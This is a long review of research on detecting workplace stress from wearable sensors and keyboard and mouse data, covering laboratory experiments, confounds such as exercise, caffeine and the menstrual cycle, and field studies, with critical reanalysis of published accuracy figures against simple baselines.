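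Two groups learned that they would have a promotion interview in 20 minutes. Before the interview, one of these groups also received a stream of chat messages from a manager asking for summaries of their work. Actors posing as human resources staff then questioned each person in both groups for a minute in front of the others. The control group instead met a friendly actor, also posing as human resources staff, and read a sales dialogue aloud in unison. This task also involved sitting, speaking and dealing with a stranger, but no evaluation.

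During the interviews, heart rate was about 17 beats per minute higher in one stress group than in the control group, and about 15 higher in the other. RMSSD was about 19 ms lower in both stress groups than in the control group. Most of that gap came from a rise in the control group's RMSSD, which Kerr and colleagues attribute to breathing in step while reading aloud. Without that rise, the interview's effect on HRV would have looked small.

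In *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection in a simulated office environment* (2023), Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues used data from this experiment to predict three levels of perceived stress, as rated by the participants themselves. The best model used mouse and keyboard data and reached an average F1 of 0.625, where random guessing among three equally common levels would give about 0.33. It scored 0.631 for arousal and 0.775 for valence. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on new people only if each person's data stay in a single fold.

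Mouse and keyboard data detected stress better than heart rate variability (HRV) did. In Medical Xpress' *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click*, Nägelin says that stressed participants moved the pointer more often and less precisely, made more typing errors and took many short pauses. She adds that heart rates differed less between the groups than in earlier studies, possibly because the control group had work to do. In many of those studies the control group could relax, so a model could succeed by distinguishing work from rest. Such a model would be of little use in an office, where most people are working whether or not they are stressed.

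The timing of the tasks may also have favoured keyboard data over HRV. Participants stopped their office work during the interview, when their bodies reacted most strongly, so ordinary typing data could come only from the periods before and after it. If the researchers compared the signals over those periods, HRV had a weaker physical reaction to detect. The ETH group next recorded real employees, in *One does not fit all* (2025).

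### Why laboratory tasks are easy to tell apart

In all four experiments, the stressful condition differed from its comparison in other ways too.

| Experiment | Stress condition | Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | Speech and arithmetic before a panel | Reading, funny clips | Speech |
| SWELL-KW | Deadline or email interruptions | The same kind of work without them | Pace of work, email use, time into the session |
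| VitaStress | Treadmill, arithmetic, speech | Sitting and listening to calming sounds | Exertion, posture, speech |
| ETH office | Interview in front of others | Reading aloud with a friendly actor | Speaking alone or in unison |

Speech is a particular problem in WESAD because only the stress condition required participants to talk. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a decision tree on all the sensors, the most important feature was variation in exhalation length, and people breathe out slowly and unevenly when they talk. The breathing sensor alone gave 88% accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their models may partly have learned to detect speaking. Removing the breathing sensor would not fully solve this, because speech also disturbs optical pulse readings.

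The experiment with students controlled for posture better than VitaStress did. In each condition, about half the students stood and half sat, and models that used only movement reached at most 74% accuracy, little more than the 70% from always answering "not stressed". VitaStress did not balance posture between the tasks and the resting baseline, and movement alone did as well there as all the features combined.

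Any task looks stressful when compared with a resting baseline. Someone who has been sitting in a comfortable chair with calming music will have a faster pulse once they start doing sums, whether or not they find them stressful. Workers rarely rest like this during the day, so a model used at work would more often have to distinguish a hard hour of work from an easier one, as in the SWELL-KW and ETH office experiments.

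A model can also distinguish the tasks by their order. In WESAD the neutral reading always came first. In SWELL-KW the neutral block had to come before the time-pressure block because it determined the deadline. Over a session of two or three hours, people tire and slump in their chairs, and the skin under a sensor may warm up or grow damp. A model can use these gradual changes to tell early recordings from late ones. Posture was the best signal in SWELL-KW, and these changes may account for some of its value.

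Laboratory stressors are also strong and isolated. The ETH researchers found no clear stress response to chat interruptions before the interview was announced, although interruptions are much more common in an office than sudden job interviews. The rules for participants also remove many ordinary influences on the signals. Participants in WESAD and VitaStress could not drink coffee or smoke for an hour beforehand. The ETH group excluded people with a chronic illness, anyone on regular medication and women using hormonal contraceptives, and banned vigorous exercise for 24 hours. These precautions are sensible in a study of stress hormones, but an employer could not impose them on staff.

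Finally, most of the labels record which task the participant was doing, regardless of how they felt. In WESAD, the model's accuracy for each student was only weakly related to how much that student's self-ratings changed between conditions. A model that mainly detected felt stress should have been clearly more accurate for the students who felt it most, although 15 people are too few to be sure. None of these problems can be found with a leave-one-subject-out test, because the held-out person went through the same procedure as everyone else.

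### Laboratory scores in research on workplace stress

Many of these scores reappear in research nominally about workers. *Machine learning-based detection of workplace stress using wearable and multimodal data* (Pareja Bernal, Ben Souissi and Golz, 2026) reviews 19 papers published between 2017 and 2025. The reported scores range from about 60% to 99%, and four papers give no score. Three papers used SWELL-KW, and one of them also used WESAD. The highest accuracy, 99.2%, comes from a paper that combined SWELL-KW with its researchers' own recordings.

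The review by Pareja Bernal and colleagues has only one entry for office employees, a doctoral thesis by Naegelin with 90 participants and an F1 of 63.1%. Both numbers match the ETH simulated-office experiment, where the "employees" were mostly students and 63.1% was the published F1 for arousal. If the entry refers to that experiment, the review contains no score from office workers at their own desks. Pareja Bernal and colleagues also describe the SWELL-KW participants as office workers, although they did assigned tasks in a three-hour experiment.

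The scores are also hard to compare because the models used different data and many samples were small. One model with an F1 of 98.5% used sleep data and a questionnaire, while another with 87% accuracy used surveys, weather and pollution data, and records of past incidents. Nine of the 12 papers that stated a sample size had fewer than 30 participants. With so few people, even the choice of algorithm can change the result substantially. For example, five algorithms applied to data from eight intensive-care nurses had accuracies between 58% and 80%.

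Pareja Bernal and colleagues conclude that machine learning can "effectively detect workplace stress", but their evidence does not support such a general claim, because their table of scores does not separate tests on new people from tests on people the model had already seen, or real jobs from simulated ones. Their criticism of the data is more persuasive. They point out that WESAD has no professional context, and that many studies claim to be about the workplace but use recordings made elsewhere.

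### What laboratory experiments can establish

Laboratory experiments are still needed because, in field studies, researchers can rarely tell exactly when stress began. In the ETH office experiment, heart rate differed between the groups during the interview, while cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, differed clearly only in the samples taken 15 and 30 minutes afterwards. Researchers need to know these delays to choose the right time window for a model.

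Random assignment also provides causal evidence, because it makes a pre-existing difference between the groups an unlikely explanation for the heart-rate gap of 15 to 17 beats per minute. The interview caused the gap, and the control group's task makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to working, sitting or talking. Between the first saliva sample and the one 15 minutes after the interview, average cortisol fell from 3.7 to 2.2 nanomoles per litre in the control group, but rose from 4.6 to 5.6 in the group with the interview alone and from 3.5 to 5.0 in the group that also had interruptions.

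Laboratory experiments induce stress and measure the body's response, but a stress detector has to infer the cause from the signal. How often a raised heart rate is due to stress depends on what else raises it during the working day, and laboratory sessions exclude those other causes by design.

Control over the situation also helps researchers find confounds. Kerr and colleagues could link the rise in the control group's RMSSD to reading in unison because they knew what everyone in the room was doing. In a recording from an ordinary office, they would probably have mistaken the same rise for relaxation.

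## Measurements of what else moves the same signals at work

A laboratory study can ban coffee for an hour and keep participants seated, but an ordinary working day includes stairs, lifting, conversation, lunch and the after-effects of poor sleep, all of which can change the signals. How much error each of these adds to a model's predictions depends on whether it also changes how stressed people say they are.

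### Three ways to mistake something else for stress

In these diagrams, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Coffee can change the signal and leave the self-report label alone:

```
coffee → faster heart ← stress → "stressed" rating
```

Coffee breaks that are unrelated to a worker's stress cause false alarms and lower the model's score, so the problem at least shows up in testing. Exercise can have the same effect. Chen, Tang and Zhou (2026), in *Contextual discriminant validity in wearable stress research across activity and datasets*, reanalysed an experiment in which 46 people played a calm exploration game or a tense survival game while sitting on an exercise bike. Pedalling at 24 km/h raised heart rate by 9.1 bpm but left stress ratings unchanged. The survival game raised stress ratings by 10.8 points but heart rate by only 1.7 bpm, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.35 to 3.7)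 that includes zero.

A meeting can change both the signal and the label:

```
faster heart ← talking ← meeting → "stressed" rating
```

In a meeting, a person's heart may speed up because they are talking, and they may separately rate the meeting as stressful. A model trained on such data can learn to associate a fast heart rate with stress even if stress itself hardly affects heart rate. The table gives invented figures for a model that flags every window recorded in a meeting as stressful, with 100 windows from each of two offices. Meetings in office A are tense performance reviews, while those in office B are friendly and most of the stress there comes from silent work on deadlines.

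| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting windows rated stressed | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Other windows rated stressed | 6 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Model's accuracy | 86% | 34% |
| Share of stressed windows found | 84% | 12% |

The model performs worse than chance in office B, even though the sensor is the same and the base rate is similar. A leave-one-subject-out test in office A would not have revealed this problem. Coffee also belongs in this diagram if people drink more of it before deadlines.

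*Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026) reports that a badge with activity sensors classified sessions of the Trier Social Stress Test well without a physiological sensor. It concludes that such badges are likely to suit everyday stress monitoring. But the test also makes people behave differently, and the badge may have detected that behaviour rather than stress.

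Differences between people can create the same pattern. *The impact of telework allowance and utilization on physiological and perceived stress*, a study of Swedish white-collar workers, took account of age, sex, body mass index and physical activity because each can influence both HRV and stress ratings. If the older staff in one company have the hardest jobs, a model could learn to detect age instead of stress.

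Excitement produces a similar signal to stress but the opposite label:

```
faster heart ← excitement → "not stressed" rating
```

*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of research on college students, warns that a model based on heart rate alone could misclassify excitement as stress. The review offers no measurement of this, but the claim follows from the high arousal that both states share.

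### Standing, walking and stairs

*Accelerometer‐based heart rate adjustment for ambulatory stress research* (Van de Ven, Gevonden and colleagues, 2024) combined data from two laboratory experiments with 197 people (average age 23). The table shows how much heart rate rose above quiet sitting during the mental tasks and above quiet standing during the physical ones. Activities included in both experiments have two figures.

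| Activity | Average rise in heart rate (bpm) |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 1.6 |
| Reaction task to avoid a tone | 2.6 and 6.7 |
| Adding numbers heard aloud | 6.8 |
| Singing task | 13.4 |
| Walking at an easy pace | 3.5 and 12.8 |
| Walking while talking | 14.3 |
| Washing dishes | 11.9 |
| Vacuum cleaning | 17.9 and 30.3 |
| Walking on stairs | 42.3 and 52.4 |

Standing up raised heart rate by about another 7 bpm, as much as the mental arithmetic did. Talking while walking raised it only 1.4 bpm more than walking without talking, but casual conversation on a walk is a poor guide to how an argument in a meeting would affect heart rate.

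The effects of exertion also outlast the movement. In the larger experiment, the tone task raised heart rate by 6.7 bpm the first time and by 14.1 bpm when participants repeated it after walking, climbing stairs and cleaning. In the two minutes of sitting just before the repeat, their heart rate was already 8.9 bpm above the original baseline, so most of the apparent increase in stress was probably left over from the exertion. An employee who sits down to a difficult email after taking the stairs would produce similar data.

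In *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could distinguish mental stress from ordinary activity, using ECG recordings of 127 people from that larger experiment. They left out stairs and treadmill running because these were too easy to recognise. They computed 55 heartbeat features from each 30-second window and tested the model on 26 people whose data had not been used to train it.

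The better of the study's two main models had an AUC of 0.74. It detected 80% of the stressed windows but also flagged about half of the unstressed ones. It correctly classified 79% of the windows in which people were standing, but only 42% of those in which they were walking, washing dishes or vacuuming. At that rate, it would label a calm cleaner as stressed for about 35 minutes of every hour of such work. Restricting the comparison to people sitting down raised the AUC only to 0.77, so movement did not explain all of the model's errors.

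The kind of stress also mattered. When Uendes and colleagues removed the singing task from the training data, the model could barely distinguish the wait before singing from unstressed periods (AUC 0.56). A model trained and tested on that task alone reached 0.76, so the heart did respond to the fear of singing in front of others, but the pattern learned from the other tasks did not carry over to it.

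### Stress and exertion at the same time

Many datasets contain stress and exercise recordings from separate sessions. Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, reports accuracies of 89% to 98% across three datasets of wristband recordings. Only one of them includes exercise, recorded separately from the stress tasks. It is much easier to distinguish a seated person doing sums from a cyclist than a calm porter from a worried one, because both porters are moving.

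*Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals* (Bosch, 2026) tested 19 people while they sat, walked and cycled. They did each activity once with a stressful task and once without. In the task, they compared each number they heard with the one three places earlier, for a small bonus, while the experimenter frowned and made disapproving noises at their mistakes.

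Only skin conductance responded reliably to the task. The task raised its average level by 31% while people sat, 12% while they walked and 22% while they cycled. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.36 for the task and 0.54 for physical activity. Heart rate, RMSSD, breathing rate and shoulder-muscle activity changed strongly with movement but not reliably with stress. Bosch concludes that devices relying on heart rate and HRV would "systematically fail" to detect such stress in moving people. That conclusion is too firm, because at most 16 people supplied usable heart data and the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

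Average skin conductance was higher in people walking calmly than in people sitting under stress, so a high reading could come from movement or stress. Chen and colleagues found no reliable change in average skin conductance between their two games or between cycling speeds. They used a wristband, which can miss mild responses that gel electrodes detect, and the games may also have caused a different kind of stress.

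A 2025 experiment with 20 people recruited from the University of Connecticut gave more encouraging results for heart rate. Participants managed a simulated aircraft on a computer in an easy round and then a hard one. During the hard round, an evaluator stood beside them, pointed out errors, sighed and took notes noisily. Eight participants pedalled under the desk throughout, at a resistance set to bring them to about half their maximum heart rate.

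Average heart rate was higher in the hard round, and the rise was similar with and without pedalling. RMSSD did not differ significantly. The constant pedalling load probably made the rise easier to detect. Bosch's participants chose their own pace, so differences in effort could have hidden a small response to stress. Few jobs keep physical effort so steady. The hard round also had three times as many alarms and instructions and always came last, so the higher heart rate may reflect mental effort or fatigue as well as the evaluator.

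### How far movement data can correct the signal

To correct for movement, researchers can use accelerometer data to estimate the heart rate that the movement should produce, then subtract it from the measured rate. They call the remainder additional heart rate. If someone's heart beats 95 times a minute and their movement accounts for 85 of those beats, the other 10 might reflect stress.

Van de Ven and colleagues built such a correction for each participant in four steps. They began with the intensity of movement, then added posture, the type of activity and movement over the previous three minutes. The full version explained 76% of the variation in heart rate outside the stress tasks, up from 56% with intensity alone. Its typical error was still about 12 bpm, larger than the response to most of the stress tasks.

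The researchers then flagged the highest 30% of each person's readings as possible stress. With uncorrected heart rate, this found only 2% of the stressful moments, because exercise produced nearly all the highest readings. The correction removed most of the effect of exercise, raising recall to 32% and precision to 31%. But this was hardly better than chance, since the stress tasks took up about 30% of the time and flagging moments at random would have scored about 30% on both. The correction was more useful for comparing people, because those whose hearts reacted most to a stress task also tended to have the highest additional heart rate. An office would be an easier test, as participants spent an unusually high 42% of the time in moderate or vigorous activity.

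The correction failed most clearly when effort changed but movement did not. When the researchers increased the resistance of an exercise bike from 50 to 150 watts at the same pedalling speed, additional heart rate rose from −14 to +30 bpm, while the accelerometer recorded much the same motion. The same error is likely when a warehouse worker carries a full box after an empty one. Step counts are even cruder than accelerometer data. *Using Heart Rate to Measure Stress in Healthcare Workers* (Almeida, Maciel and colleagues, 2026) found that smartwatch heart rate and step counts did not clearly separate the tasks staff performed in a hospital simulation, which ranged from turning a patient face down to reading a urine bag.

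Using more sensors can help a model avoid confusing stress with exercise, but the model can still miss the stress. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026) gave a model heart rate, HRV, skin conductance and movement data from six people who rested, cycled hard and took a version of the Trier test. The model recognised 83% of the cycling windows but only half of the psychological stress windows, classifying the rest of those as resting. Adding salivary cortisol raised recognition of psychological stress from 50% to 83%. Six people are too few for precise percentages, and cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the task began, which is too late to prompt someone to take a break.

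Discarding all data from periods of activity may also remove part of the response to stress. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that stress can itself change how much people move, with some becoming less active and others exercising to relieve it.

### Influences that a worn sensor does not identify

A watch may register the effect of a drug, a drink or an illness but not the cause. *Caffeine on the mind*, a pilot study of men, notes that caffeine's effects on the heart vary greatly with genes, habitual intake, age and sex. Subtracting a fixed number of beats per minute for each cup of coffee would therefore be wrong for many people. Nicotine, a large meal and a fever can all raise heart rate. A warm room increases sweating and is hard to distinguish from a fever with a skin-temperature sensor.

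The precautions researchers take in experiments suggest what they expect to interfere with the signals. Kaya and colleagues asked participants to avoid caffeine, alcohol and vigorous exercise for at least eight hours beforehand. They scheduled every session between noon and 3 p.m., about six hours after waking, because cortisol changes over the day. Van de Ven and colleagues excluded people taking beta-blockers, antidepressants and other drugs that affect the nerves controlling the heart. An employee who starts taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart, might seem much calmer at work than before.

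The menstrual cycle's effect on heart rate and heart rate variability is one of the better measured. Jasinski, Presby and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel method for quantifying fluctuations in wearable derived daily cardiovascular parameters*, analysed data from 11,590 users of a wristband made by Whoop, which employed most of the researchers. Among women not using hormonal contraception, resting heart rate averaged 2.7 bpm higher in the last week of the cycle than on days 2 to 8, and RMSSD was 4.7 ms lower. Among women on the pill, both differences were close to zero. *Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Variability Across the Menstrual Cycle*, a review, found the same general pattern in most studies but no significant change in some.

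These shifts are small compared with the effect of climbing a flight of stairs, but they last for days and go in the same direction as stress. If an employer's system set a woman's baseline in the first week of her cycle, it could report rising strain in the fourth week even if her work had not changed. Jasinski and colleagues also found that resting heart rate was 0.9 bpm higher at weekends, so a system that compared working days with days off might rate working days as less stressful.

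Poor sleep is harder to classify because it can affect a person's body, mood and rating of the day at once. It also interacts with other influences, such as the menstrual cycle. *The menstrual cycle through the lens of a wearable device* (Gonzalez, O'Day and colleagues, 2026) reports greater cycle variability in women who slept six hours than in those who slept eight. A watch can estimate how long someone slept, but it can't detect whether a sick child or worry about work kept them awake.

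### Typing and mouse data

Keyboard and mouse data avoid some of these problems, but they also vary with the task, the device and the software. Everybody in the simulated office at ETH Zurich did the same kinds of task. In a real company, someone copying figures from a form types steadily, while someone writing a delicate letter stops and deletes. A trackpad produces different pointer movements from a mouse, and unfamiliar software makes people hesitate. If the accounts department changes its software during the end-of-year rush, a model could learn to recognise the new software and appear to detect stress.

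Writing with an AI assistant would change the record more drastically. A long passage can appear without any keystrokes, followed by a pause for reading and a few deletions. A person who dictates and uses the keyboard only to fix mistakes would have a very high rate of corrections per keystroke, even when relaxed. Logging software can record which program is open and which device moves the pointer, so an analyst could at least compare similar work. But it may not record that a pasted paragraph came from an assistant on the worker's phone.

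## Field studies of workers on site and at home

Researchers have rarely tested stress sensing on people doing their own jobs. Jack, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health monitoring in the workplace using artificial intelligence*, screened 5,421 articles from before April 2024 and found 13 studies that used AI to monitor employees' mental health in an actual workplace. Eight took place in offices and four in healthcare, and one followed police officers. Ten monitored stress. One of the other three, with 816 healthcare workers, used repeated questionnaires and no sensors.

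Jack and colleagues included few studies because they left out preprints, remote work and any study that reused another group's dataset. Sharma and colleagues accepted reused data and studies of students, so they were able to review 34 studies of wearables in everyday life. However, 24 of those relied on data that someone else had collected, so there are many more papers about stress in the field than field recordings.

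The accuracies in the 13 workplace studies range from 62% to 99%. Jack and colleagues warn that the high values may be misleading. For example, in one study they list, Soto and colleagues (2021) predicted the stress of 14 knowledge workers with 77% accuracy, but with a precision of 32% and a recall of 26%. If all three figures come from the same test, about 18% of the cases were stressed, and a model that always predicted "not stressed" would have been 82% accurate.

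In another study, eight emergency physicians wore a research wristband on shift. The best model recognised 74% of the stressed periods and 63% of the unstressed ones. That is better than chance, but if 10% of a shift were stressful, about four in five of the model's alerts would be false.

### The ETH Zurich field study

*One does not fit all* describes the eight-week study of 36 real office employees that the ETH group ran after its simulated-office study. The researchers recorded mouse movements, typing and heart activity during working hours and trained regression models to predict the employees' own stress ratings. They scored the models by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions and the ratings are in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

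The last column of the table converts each result into the approximate chance that the model picks the more stressful of two moments, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Rank correlation | Picks the more stressful moment |
|---|---|---|
| General, tested on unseen people | 0.078 | 53% |
| General, with each feature's course over time | 0.096 | 53% |
| Personalised, mouse and keyboard | 0.188 | 56% |
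| Personalised, best algorithm and features | 0.296 | 60% |

The general model would be almost useless to an employer who wanted to use it for new staff. The personalised models did better in blocked cross-validation, which keeps stretches of time together so that neighbouring recordings are less likely to be split between the training and test data. This is a fairer test than a random split, but it is usually still a little easier than real use because some of the training blocks may come from after the test block.

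The highest figure, 0.296, needs the most caution because it is the best result from several algorithms and sets of features. If ten unrelated models with no skill were tested on 80 ratings from one employee, chance alone would typically put each model's rank correlation about 0.11 above or below zero, and the best of the ten would average about 0.17. How much chance inflated the 0.296 depends on whether the researchers chose the best algorithms and features using data that they kept out of the final test.

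*An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* reports that the same group's best laboratory model reached an F1 of 0.625 for three levels of perceived stress. This was clearly better than guessing, which would score about 0.33. The general field model's rank correlation of 0.078 was barely better than guessing, which would score zero. The two scores cannot be compared directly because they use different metrics, and the deliberate pressure on some of the laboratory participants probably also spread the ratings out. Measuring the drop in performance would require scoring both datasets in the same way.

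Part of the shortfall may come from the ratings, since a model's predictions cannot closely match unreliable answers. The field results are also not unusually poor. *Measuring affective state*, which used several kinds of sensor over a long period, reports average rank correlations of 0.28 for valence and 0.36 for arousal with personalised models, which significantly outperformed general ones.

A sample of 36 people is small, but normal for studies that log computer use for months. *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies* describes two such pilots from 2021 and 2022, which lasted two to five months and had 38 and 19 participants. Other researchers can request the ETH group's data from a public repository.

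### An earlier study of mouse movements

An earlier field study with twice as many people found a link between stress and mouse movements. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, recorded employees of a large European technology company for seven weeks. Of the 496 people the company invited, 71 agreed to take part and 70 supplied usable data. Twice a day, at random times, software prompted them to report how they felt and saved the previous 30 minutes of mouse movements.

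The researchers counted a report as stressed only if the person felt both unpleasant and highly aroused, which excluded pleasant excitement. Of the 1,829 reports, 185 (10.1%) met this definition.

Neither mouse speed nor accuracy (how seldom the mouse changed direction) had a clear link with stress on its own, but the combination of the two did. Stress was more likely when people moved the mouse fast with many changes of direction, or slowly with few. When speed and accuracy each shifted by one standard deviation, in opposite directions, the odds of stress were about 1.5 times as high. For someone with the average 10% probability of stress, this raises the probability to about 15%, so about 85% of recordings with this pattern would still come from people who were not stressed.

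Banholzer and colleagues found evidence of an association between mouse use and stress, but they did not test whether a model could detect stress in new recordings. As they acknowledge, a difficult task may change how people use the mouse and separately make them feel stressed, so stress itself may not affect mouse use. The software also recorded nothing when people were away from their computers, for example in a meeting, so the study provides little evidence about stress that arises at those times.

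An experiment from the same year gives some reason to suspect that the task, rather than stress, explains the field result. Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, had 994 people do four mouse tasks under high or low stress. The two groups reported different levels of stress, but neither conventional statistics nor machine learning showed a clear, systematic relationship between stress and mouse use. This makes it hard to treat the field pattern as a general sign of stress, but it doesn't refute the field result, because the participants were not doing their usual work and stress at work may be stronger or last longer.

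### Heart rate variability in the Tesserae project

The Tesserae project, which enrolled 757 information workers in the United States in 2018, is large enough to make small sample size a less convincing explanation for the ETH models' poor results, at least for heart data. Participants wore a Garmin wristband day and night for 56 days and answered a short survey once a day. Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 657 of them in *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*.

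HRV computed over periods from five minutes to 24 hours explained an average of 1% of the variation in stress ratings. HRV over the working day, from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., explained the most, at 2.2%, more than HRV in the minutes just before or after the survey. With 14,695 ratings, the relationship was statistically significant but tiny.

| What the model used | Variation in stress explained |
|---|---|
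| HRV during working hours | 2.2% |
| The same, plus each person's usual level of stress | 42.0% |
| Anxiety, positive mood and negative mood from the same survey | 54.7% |
| Anxiety, both moods and HRV | 54.8% |

The identity of the person answering predicted the stress rating far better than anything the wristband recorded. The answers about anxiety and mood have an unfair advantage because people gave them at the same time as the stress rating. Even so, adding HRV to those answers improved the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. Martinez and colleagues fitted these models to all the data without testing them on held-out participants, so the figure for a new employee would probably be lower than 2.2%.

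Once the model accounted for the other HRV measures, a higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power was associated with less stress. This should worry anybody who sells a stress score based on that ratio, because one would expect the opposite if the ratio rose with sympathetic activity.

A year later, 327 of the same people took part for another week. This time the survey also asked when the most stressful part of the day had begun and ended, so that the researchers could compute HRV for that period. HRV from the stressful period explained 2.2% of the variation in stress at the time of the survey, less than the 3.2% explained by HRV from the whole working day. When the researchers instead predicted how stressful that period had been, the figures were 1.5% and 2.3%. Inaccurate timing may still partly explain the weak results, because people had to remember the hours, but it can hardly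 be the only cause.

Sensor noise is another possible explanation. RMSSD averaged 72 ms during working hours and 65 ms over the full 24 hours, though the 24-hour average would be expected to be higher because it includes sleep. Movement during the day may have inflated the readings, as it did in the comparisons with an ECG. Missing data were also common, and only about 40% of the 36,792 possible daily records (657 people over 56 days) were usable.

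The participants also rarely reported high stress. Only 691 of the 14,695 ratings, or 4.7%, were "a lot of stress" or "a great deal of stress". A study of more stressed workers might find a stronger relationship.

Martinez and colleagues list three smaller field studies that used HRV from wearables and had reported better results. In a study of 15 people, a model reached 56% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. In a study of 35 people, with three levels of stress, accuracy was 59% against a baseline of 40%. A study of eight people had the highest accuracy, 78% against a baseline of 59%.

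### An F1 of 0.75 and what it is worth

Booth, Vrzakova and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Stress Prediction in the Age of Wearables*, used far more of the Tesserae data than HRV alone, including physical activity, sleep, heart rate and phone use from 606 participants. Jack and colleagues, in their table of results, list the best model as a random forest with an F1 of 0.75, an accuracy of 62%, a precision of 65% and a recall of 89%.

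Booth and colleagues compared their models with versions trained on shuffled stress scores, since shuffling removes any real link between the sensor data and the scores. The real models did significantly better, with effects the researchers describe as small to moderate. This comparison is a sound way to show that the sensor data contain some information about stress, but it doesn't show that the predictions are good enough to use.

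For that, it helps to work out how many of the cases were stressed. Let *p* be that share. The model misses 11% of the stressed cases, which is 0.11*p* of all cases. It finds 0.89*p*, and because these make up 65% of its "stressed" answers, the false alarms must come to 0.89*p* × 0.35/0.65, or about 0.48*p*. The two kinds of error together account for the 38% of cases that it gets wrong:

$$0.11p+0.48p\approx0.38\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.65$$

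About 65% of the cases were stressed (62% to 67%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). A model that ignored the sensors and always predicted "stressed" would therefore be right about 65% of the time, which gives a baseline for the model's accuracy.

| Measure | Random forest | Always "stressed" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Unstressed cases recognised | about 13% | 0% |
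| Balanced accuracy | about 51% | 50% |

Always answering "stressed" scores higher than the random forest on accuracy and F1, and the random forest is barely better than chance on balanced accuracy. The reconstruction is approximate, because averaging scores over several rounds of testing can make them slightly inconsistent with one another. But the F1 of always answering "stressed" stays above 0.75 across the range that rounding allows.

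This fits the comparison with shuffled scores. A model that answers "stressed" at random in 65% of cases has an F1 of about 0.65, so a model can easily exceed that and still score lower than one that always answers "stressed". Booth and colleagues interpret their results cautiously and conclude that further gains may require other kinds of sensor and more information about context. The 0.75 is misleading when a review or sales brochure quotes it without these baselines.

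It is also unclear what "stressed" meant in the 65% figure. In the sample that Martinez and colleagues analysed, 64% of the ratings were above "no stress at all". If Booth and colleagues set their cut-off there, they counted people who reported "very little stress" as stressed. The match could be a coincidence, because a cut-off based on each person's own average might produce a similar share.

### Many people or many weeks

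Much of the field research on workers uses two other datasets. The table, based on the review by Sharma and colleagues, compares them with Tesserae.

| Dataset | Workers | Number | Duration | Worn devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET (2018) | Staff of technology, banking and public-sector organisations | 1,002 | 5 days | Wristband, chest patch |
| TILES-2018 | Hospital staff | 212 | 10 weeks | Fitbit, sensor garment |
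| Tesserae | Information workers | 757 | 56 days | Garmin wristband |

SWEET has the most participants but covers only five days for each. It is suited to testing whether a general model works on people it was not trained on, and the chest patch should give better heart data than a wristband alone. Five days is too short to show whether a personalised model still works a month later. Those days may also fall in an unusually quiet or frantic week, and a researcher could not tell.

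TILES-2018 is better suited to following changes within a person. Besides the wristband and the garment, the hospital study used audio recorders and location sensors, which can help tell a stressful hour from a merely active one. *The Rise of Wearable Devices during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes what appears to be the same 212 staff and says that a deep-learning model trained on their data produced "good scores". It also says that results may differ for employees who work at night, a serious reservation in a hospital, where night work is a likely confound.

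Sharma and colleagues found 221 papers citing one of these three datasets, so any peculiarity in how SWEET or Tesserae measured stress can affect a large part of the literature. Other field datasets tend to be much smaller. One followed eight Dutch police officers for 15 to 55 weeks, and another followed 74 office workers for four weeks.

### Remote workers and their computers

Studies of people working from home lose some of the data available on site. An employer cannot easily install location sensors in employees' homes, and a badge that logs movement between rooms has nothing there to connect to. The computer becomes the main source of data, though a person may use a company laptop, a private desktop and a phone in one day.

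In *Advancing the Understanding and Measurement of Workplace Stress in Remote Information Workers*, Morshed, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by recruiting people who mostly used a single work computer. Participants also needed Windows, a webcam and the desktop version of Outlook, and could not work in virtual machines. The researchers followed a final sample of 46 employees of a large technology company for four weeks.

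The software logged email, calendar entries, typing, mouse use and open programs. It also used the webcam to estimate facial movements, heart rate and breathing. About once an hour, participants rated their stress over the previous 30 minutes, which produced 4,747 ratings. The researchers split each person's ratings into "low" and "high" at the point that made the two groups as equal as possible.

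| How they trained the model | F1 for momentary stress |
|---|---|
| Random split, with the same people in training and test data | 0.78 |
| 15 days of a person's data included, tested on later days | 0.68 |
| Other people's data only | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 0.48 |

The model did no better than guessing on people who were not in its training data, even though everyone in the study worked at one company and used the same software. This is the clearest case of a general model failing in real work. A supplier's customers would probably differ from one another much more than these colleagues did.

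The 0.78 is less impressive than it looks, partly because the full model used participants' answers about sleep, meals and caffeine as well as passive data. Sleep was the best single group of features, with an F1 of 0.72, ahead of facial movements at 0.68 and the webcam's heart and breathing data at 0.63. People reported their sleep once each morning, so all the stress ratings from one day were paired with the same bedtime and number of awakenings. With a random split, a model could use those numbers to identify the day and predict the stress level reported at other hours of it. This shortcut would produce a high score even if sleep had no effect on stress, although it does have one.

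The 0.68 is the more useful result because the test days came after the training days. It suggests that a personalised model can learn something about a remote worker, but only after three weeks of hourly questions. Morshed and colleagues note that so many prompts may disrupt work. An employee who changes jobs or gets a new computer might have to start again.

Individual signals correlated very weakly with stress. The correlation was 0.05 for keyboard activity, compared with 0.55 for how demanding people said their work was at that moment. Participants were most comfortable sharing keyboard and mouse data and least comfortable with the webcam, although facial movements predicted stress better than records of computer use did.

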